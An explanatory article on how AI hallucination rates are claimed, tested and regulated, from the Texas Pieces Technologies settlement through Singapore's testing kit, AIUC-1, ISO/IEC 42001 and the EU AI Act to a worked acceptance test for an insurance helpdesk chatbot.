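In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled a case with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, over the hallucination rate it advertised. Its software summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals were using it. According to the attorney general's press release, Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000". Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI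 advertising* reports that the company also claimed a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same rate.

The attorney general's investigation found that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and, as Healthcare Dive reports, stood by its error rate. The company paid no money but agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to ensure that hospital staff understand how far they should rely on the software. Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm, adds that disclosures about such metrics must be clear and conspicuous. The settlement did not resolve what the true error rate was, and the attorney general's press release contains no estimate.

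Texas brought the case under its existing law against deceptive trade practices. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* concludes that states don't need new legislation to regulate AI. A vendor that advertises a hallucination rate should therefore expect to defend it.

By the rule of three, a company needs to test about 300,000 randomly chosen cases and find no severe errors before it can say with 95% confidence that a system's severe error rate is below 1 in 100,000. If it finds any, it needs to test more cases.

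| Severe errors found | Cases needed to support "under 1 in 100,000" |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 300,000 |
| 1 | About 474,000 |
| 2 | About 630,000 |

With several hospitals using the software every day, Pieces might well have produced 300,000 summaries, but checking them all would be hard. If a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the work would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. A company could instead count the errors that hospital staff report, but then it would count summaries with unnoticed errors as correct. A more practical test of 3,000 summaries, all free of severe errors, would support a claim of about 1 severe error in 1,000 summaries, which is a hundred times the advertised rate.

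The press release doesn't specify what the 100,000 are. If they are summaries, the claimed rate would allow a severe error in one summary in 100,000. If they are individual statements and a summary contains 20 of them, it would allow a severe error in one summary in 5,000.

The word "severe" is also open to interpretation. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes a definition from the case that describes a hallucination as output that is "incorrect or misleading". This is broad enough to include a summary that is true but leaves out an allergy. Someone has to decide which of these errors are severe, and a strict reviewer could easily count several times as many as a lenient one. A hospital reading such an advertisement needs to know how "severe" was defined as well as the reported rate.

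### Singapore's starter kit

Singapore has published some of the most detailed official guidance on testing products for hallucination. Its media and telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), released the voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* in January 2026. The kit draws on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA launched in 2025 with the AI Verify Foundation, a body it had set up to develop testing tools. The pilot paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations that were using generative AI across 10 industries, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *Singapore Unveils Insights from world's first technical testing of real world applications*.

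The kit covers tests of the whole product (output testing) and then of its parts (component testing). The parts are worth testing even when the answers look fine, because a chatbot can answer correctly after retrieving irrelevant documents but may get the next question wrong. In an earlier exercise with IMDA, the testing company Resaro examined a Singapore Airlines search assistant. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* presents that exercise as a model for testing similar products.

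For hallucination, IMDA recommends checking that a product answers accurately within its own subject and declines questions outside it. Companies should check automated graders against human experts on a sample of answers, and report how much results vary between runs.

IMDA rejects a single pass mark for every product. Each company sets its own before testing, so that it can't change the mark to suit the results, and documents the evidence for any later change. The company might require the product to do at least as well as the staff it replaces, or as its own previous version. For the most serious harms, IMDA recommends allowing no test failures. It also warns that a product can pass with 99% accuracy while the remaining 1% of its answers are dangerous.

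IMDA's advice on sample size is much less demanding. It suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These samples are large enough to identify a bad product but too small to certify a very good one. Even if a product answered every question correctly, the upper bound on its error rate would be almost 6% with 50 random questions and 1.5% with 200.

A footnote in the kit also wrongly gives 10,000 prompts as roughly enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only about 63%. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

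### AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, and a company can earn a certificate for meeting it. Under requirement D002 of the July 2026 version, outside experts must test for hallucinated outputs at least every three months. Other requirements call for safeguards against hallucination and a plan for handling any hallucination that causes customers a substantial financial loss. A certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells customer-service agents.

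The published requirements don't include a maximum hallucination rate. An assessor must have relevant skills, choose a method suited to the product's risks, and record the results and any fixes. A certificate is therefore evidence that someone outside the company recently tested for hallucinations. Buyers have to ask for the test report to learn how many the assessor found.

ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds a certificate, describes 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category if they were spread evenly. If an agent passed all 417 tests in one category, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.7%. That bound holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use, which tests of this kind rarely are.

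Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, questions how independent the certification is. The vendor chooses the auditor and which parts of its business to include, while AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Selling insurance could make AIUC more careful, because it loses money when a product it insures goes wrong. But it also earns money from each new customer, and outsiders can't easily tell which incentive is stronger. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on too few assessors or testing methods could create false confidence.

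ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to develop or run AI. An auditor certifying a company might check that it has a process for testing its products and follows it. The standard sets no limit on wrong answers, so two companies could hold the same certificate while one company's product hallucinates ten times as often as the other's. The certificate is still useful, since a company with no process for handling updates probably won't notice when an update makes its chatbot worse.

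### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The accuracy rules in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their instructions must declare that level and how the provider measured it. The article gives no number. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art.

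These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the start to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly to give companies time to get the technical standards they need. A guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, lists the European standard on accuracy and robustness as still in development.

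Until that standard exists, providers can largely choose what to measure. One could declare its system's accuracy on a multiple-choice test, and another the share of customer questions its system answers correctly. The duty to name the metric should at least make the difference visible. It wouldn't help most helpdesks, though, because it applies only to high-risk systems. The high-risk list includes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance, but a chatbot that only explains policies would probably fall outside it.

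### Outside audits of AI developers

Outside auditors can also examine the companies that develop the models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of AI developers, describes two kinds of assessment. Confirmatory assessments examine how a developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions are well supported, while robustness assessments use independent methods. A confirmatory assessment of OpenAI could show why GPT-5 Thinking's error rate per claim fell so sharply between two of the company's reports. Such assessments would make developers' published rates more trustworthy, but an insurer would still have to test the helpdesk built on the model.

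None of these schemes gives a maximum hallucination rate that every product has to meet.

| Scheme | Status | Requirement on hallucination or accuracy | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's starter kit | Voluntary guidance | Test the product and its parts | Each company sets its own |
| AIUC-1 | Voluntary certificate | Outside tests at least every three months | None in the published requirements |
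| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary certificate | Manage AI risks through set procedures | None |
| Article 15 | Law, from December 2027 | Reach and declare a level of accuracy | "Appropriate", with no number |

The lack of a common limit on error rates is reasonable, because a rate that would be harmless in a film guide could be disastrous in a hospital. But it means that buyers can learn very little about how often a product is wrong from the label "certified" or "compliant".

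### The case for public tests

A buyer choosing between ten chatbots probably can't afford to test each one privately. A public benchmark uses the same questions for every model, and someone else has already paid to write them. Vendors also can't easily tailor it to one sale. A vendor that designs its own test can choose easy questions or a lenient grader without the buyer knowing. Thomson Reuters, for example, reported much higher accuracy for its legal research tool than the Stanford audit did.

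IMDA supports using public benchmarks to save effort and give companies a common point of comparison, provided that the benchmarks are well designed and represent the product's actual use. This condition excludes many hallucination benchmarks. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) finds that they often cover a single task, such as answering questions, summarising or holding a conversation, whereas a helpdesk may do all three for one customer. IMDA also notes that current leaderboards mostly rank models rather than the products built from them.

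A vendor can't easily tailor a public test to one buyer, but a developer can train a model to do well on it, and the test's questions may already be in the training data. If large contracts came to depend on one score, developers would have an even stronger reason to train for it, and the score would become a worse guide to how the model performs outside the test.

Public scores are good enough for drawing up a shortlist but too weak for the final decision, especially between models a few points apart. A model that often invents answers on several different tests is probably unsuitable for a helpdesk, and a buyer can reject it without spending more money. IMDA lists the shortage of tests for specific industries and local laws as a gap, particularly in healthcare and finance. An industry could get some of the benefits of both public and private tests by publishing the method and keeping the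 questions secret. For example, insurers could jointly pay an independent tester to write new questions each year.

### An acceptance test for an insurance helpdesk

The following example uses invented figures. An insurer wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about home and travel policies. It first records what it is testing, including the model version, reasoning setting, instructions, policy documents and filters. Then it draws 600 questions at random from the 40,000 that customers asked its human staff last year. It removes names and addresses but keeps the spelling mistakes and vague questions, because the chatbot will have to handle them too.

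Before anyone sees an answer, the insurer defines a severe error as any mistake that could make a customer lose cover, miss a deadline or spend money that the policy won't repay. Giving the wrong opening hours for the phone line is a minor error.

An omission can be severe. Suppose a customer asks whether a travel policy covers a stolen phone. It does, up to £300, but the customer has to pay the first £75 and report the theft to the police within 24 hours. The chatbot replies, "Yes, up to £300." Under IMDA's kit, the answer's precision (the share of its claims that are correct) is 100%, but its completeness (the share of the expected facts it includes) is 50%, because it leaves out two of the four: the £75 payment and the police report. A customer who doesn't know about the police report could lose the whole claim.

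People then grade all 240 of the 600 answers where an error could be severe, such as those about cover, claims and cancellation. They find 14 errors, one of them severe. An automated grader checks the other 360 answers and flags 22, and people confirm that 9 of these are errors. People also check a random half of the 338 answers that the grader passed and find 2 errors, which suggests about 4 in all 338. The estimated total is 14 + 9 + 4 = 27 errors in 600 answers, or 4.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.7% to 6.3%.

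People have graded 431 answers, which takes about 36 hours at five minutes each. Checking only 80 of the 240 high-stakes answers would have saved time, but even if none of those 80 had contained a severe error, the upper bound on severe errors would have been about 1.5% of all questions, which is above the insurer's limit.

The insurer also writes a stress set of 150 questions and scores it separately. Some ask how to use a benefit that doesn't exist, some concern rare clauses or withdrawn policies, and some ask for legal advice that the chatbot should decline to give. The chatbot gets 18 wrong. Adding these questions to the main test would give 45 errors in 750 questions, or 6%, which is not the error rate for either ordinary use or the stress set.

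| Measure | Limit set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 95% upper bound below 1% | 1 in 600, upper bound 0.8% |
| All errors | Top of the 95% interval below 7% | 4.5%, interval 2.7% to 6.3% |
| Questions passed to staff | At most 15% | 66 in 600, or 11% |
| Stress set | No set rate, but staff investigate every failure | 18 in 150 |

The limit on questions sent to staff stops the chatbot from passing by refusing to answer. Its error rate on the 534 questions it answered is 5.1%.

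The chatbot narrowly passes, since a second severe error would have raised the upper bound to slightly over 1%. Even a chatbot with a true severe error rate of 0.2%, far below the limit, would have about a one in three chance of making two or more severe errors in 600 questions and failing. With 2,000 questions, the same limit would allow up to 12 severe errors, and that chatbot would almost certainly pass. A vendor confident in its product might be willing to pay for the larger test.

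Even if the chatbot passes, the insurer should find out what caused the one severe error. If the chatbot read an old version of a policy, for instance, removing that document might prevent many similar errors.

### Updates and monitoring

The insurer repeats the test whenever the vendor changes the model and after any major change to the instructions or the document search. Its contract has to require the vendor to announce these changes. AIUC-1 gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of a change that should need formal approval. That threshold would be far too loose here, because a 10-point fall in accuracy would raise the error rate from 4.5% to 14.5%.

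Suppose that after an update the estimated rate rises to 6%. The top of the interval is now about 8%, so the chatbot fails, although the rise could be due to chance. Staff can learn more by comparing old and new answers to the same questions and reading the ones that went from right to wrong. If most of them confuse two similar policies, the update has probably caused a real problem. The insurer should also replace some questions for each test without showing the vendor the new ones, because the vendor might otherwise fix only those answers.

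After launch, people grade 100 random answers a week and investigate if they find 10 or more errors. At the original error rate of 4.5%, this rule would cause a false alarm less than once a year. If the rate doubled to 9%, the chance of triggering an investigation would be about 41% in any one week and almost 90% over four weeks. Complaints may reveal a sudden problem sooner, but only if customers realise the answer was wrong.

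### What the test would miss

A benchmark could easily miss rare severe errors. If one answer in 5,000 contained a severe error, a test of 600 questions would have an 89% chance of finding none. A helpdesk that used the system to answer 10,000 questions a week would give about two severely wrong answers a week.

The test questions came from conversations with human staff, and people may ask a chatbot different things. Some will paste in a whole letter from a builder, or ask something they would be embarrassed to ask a person. The test also uses single questions, so it misses errors that appear only after several turns, such as when a customer mentions a second property and the chatbot mixes up the two policies.

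Graders can share the chatbot's mistakes. If the insurer's guidance describes an exclusion wrongly, the chatbot will repeat the error and the graders will mark it correct. An occasional check by someone using the original policy wording would catch some of these errors.

Last year's questions also can't represent an event that hasn't happened yet. After a major flood, thousands of customers might ask about temporary housing in the same week, but that subject came up only twice in the 600 questions. The insurer could write flood questions in advance and grade far more than 100 answers a week during a flood.
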